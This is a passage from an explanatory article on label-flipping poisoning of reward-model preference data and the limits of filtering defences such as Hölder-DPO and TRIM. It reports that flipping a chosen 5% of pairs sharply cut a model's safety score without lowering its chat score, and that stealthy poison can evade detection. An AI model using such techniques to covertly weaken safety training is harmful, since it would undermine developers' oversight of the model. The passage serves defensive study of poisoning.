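Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the safety score on RewardBench from 92.30 to 94.20 for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 94.86 to 96.46 for a 3-billion-parameter model. Removing 4% at random gave 92.97 and 94.32. The gains from removing low-scoring pairs are modest compared with the variation between runs. Flipping 0.5% of the labels at random, which should not have helped, raised the smaller model's score to 93.24.

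The same features can identify the pairs whose labels matter most for safety. When Shi and colleagues flipped the 5% of pairs with the highest scores, the smaller model's safety score fell to 71.76, but its ordinary chat score did not fall. Flipping the pairs with the largest reward margins did slightly less damage to safety but cut the chat score from 89.39 to 57.54, which a developer would notice.

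A flip negates a pair's score, so the filter should remove these particular flips first if the features come from an uncorrupted reward model. Shi and colleagues did not test this or report how much planted poison the filter finds. The filter would miss flips in pairs with scores near zero and poison unrelated to safety.

### Honest pairs that look wrong

When Shi and colleagues removed 10% of the pairs instead of 4%, the safety scores fell back to 93.42 and 95.76. They suggest that a larger cut discards rare but informative borderline cases that the reward model needs in order to generalize.

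A filter based on a model's disagreement with the labels can't distinguish a wrong label from an unusual but honest preference. Suppose 2% of the pairs come from people who want blunt answers, and the model has learned from everyone else to prefer tactful ones, with a margin of 2. The first group's labels then have a margin of −2. DPO gives each of these pairs a weight of 0.88 out of a possible 1, so they still strongly affect training. Hölder-DPO gives each a weight of 0.0125, about 8% of the largest weight it can give any pair. This would remove most of the group's influence on the model, just as it would an attacker's.

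Some of the removed pairs may not be mislabeled. Fujisawa and colleagues applied their method to HH-RLHF without adding any flips, and it estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Removing those pairs improved the results of every training method they compared. But when they read some of the removed pairs, they found many in which both responses answered a harmful request that a model should refuse. An annotator who picks either of two bad answers isn't necessarily making a mistake.

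Filtering can make a model worse than having no defence. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict numbers, such as house prices. One of the defences, TRIM, repeatedly fits a model and keeps the points that fit best for the next round. In a small example with poison close to the clean points, TRIM rejected several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones. The poison had tilted the fitted line, so some genuine points were farthest from it, and removing them tilted it more.

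The researchers also tested TRIM and two other defences on four real datasets, including ones on loans and heart disease. When the attacker prioritised stealth over damage, most of the defences led to higher prediction error than using all the data. Some helped against more conspicuous attacks, but only at poisoning rates below about 15%. Many such defences also require the defender to specify the poisoning rate in advance, and an overestimate makes them discard good data, even when the dataset contains no poison.
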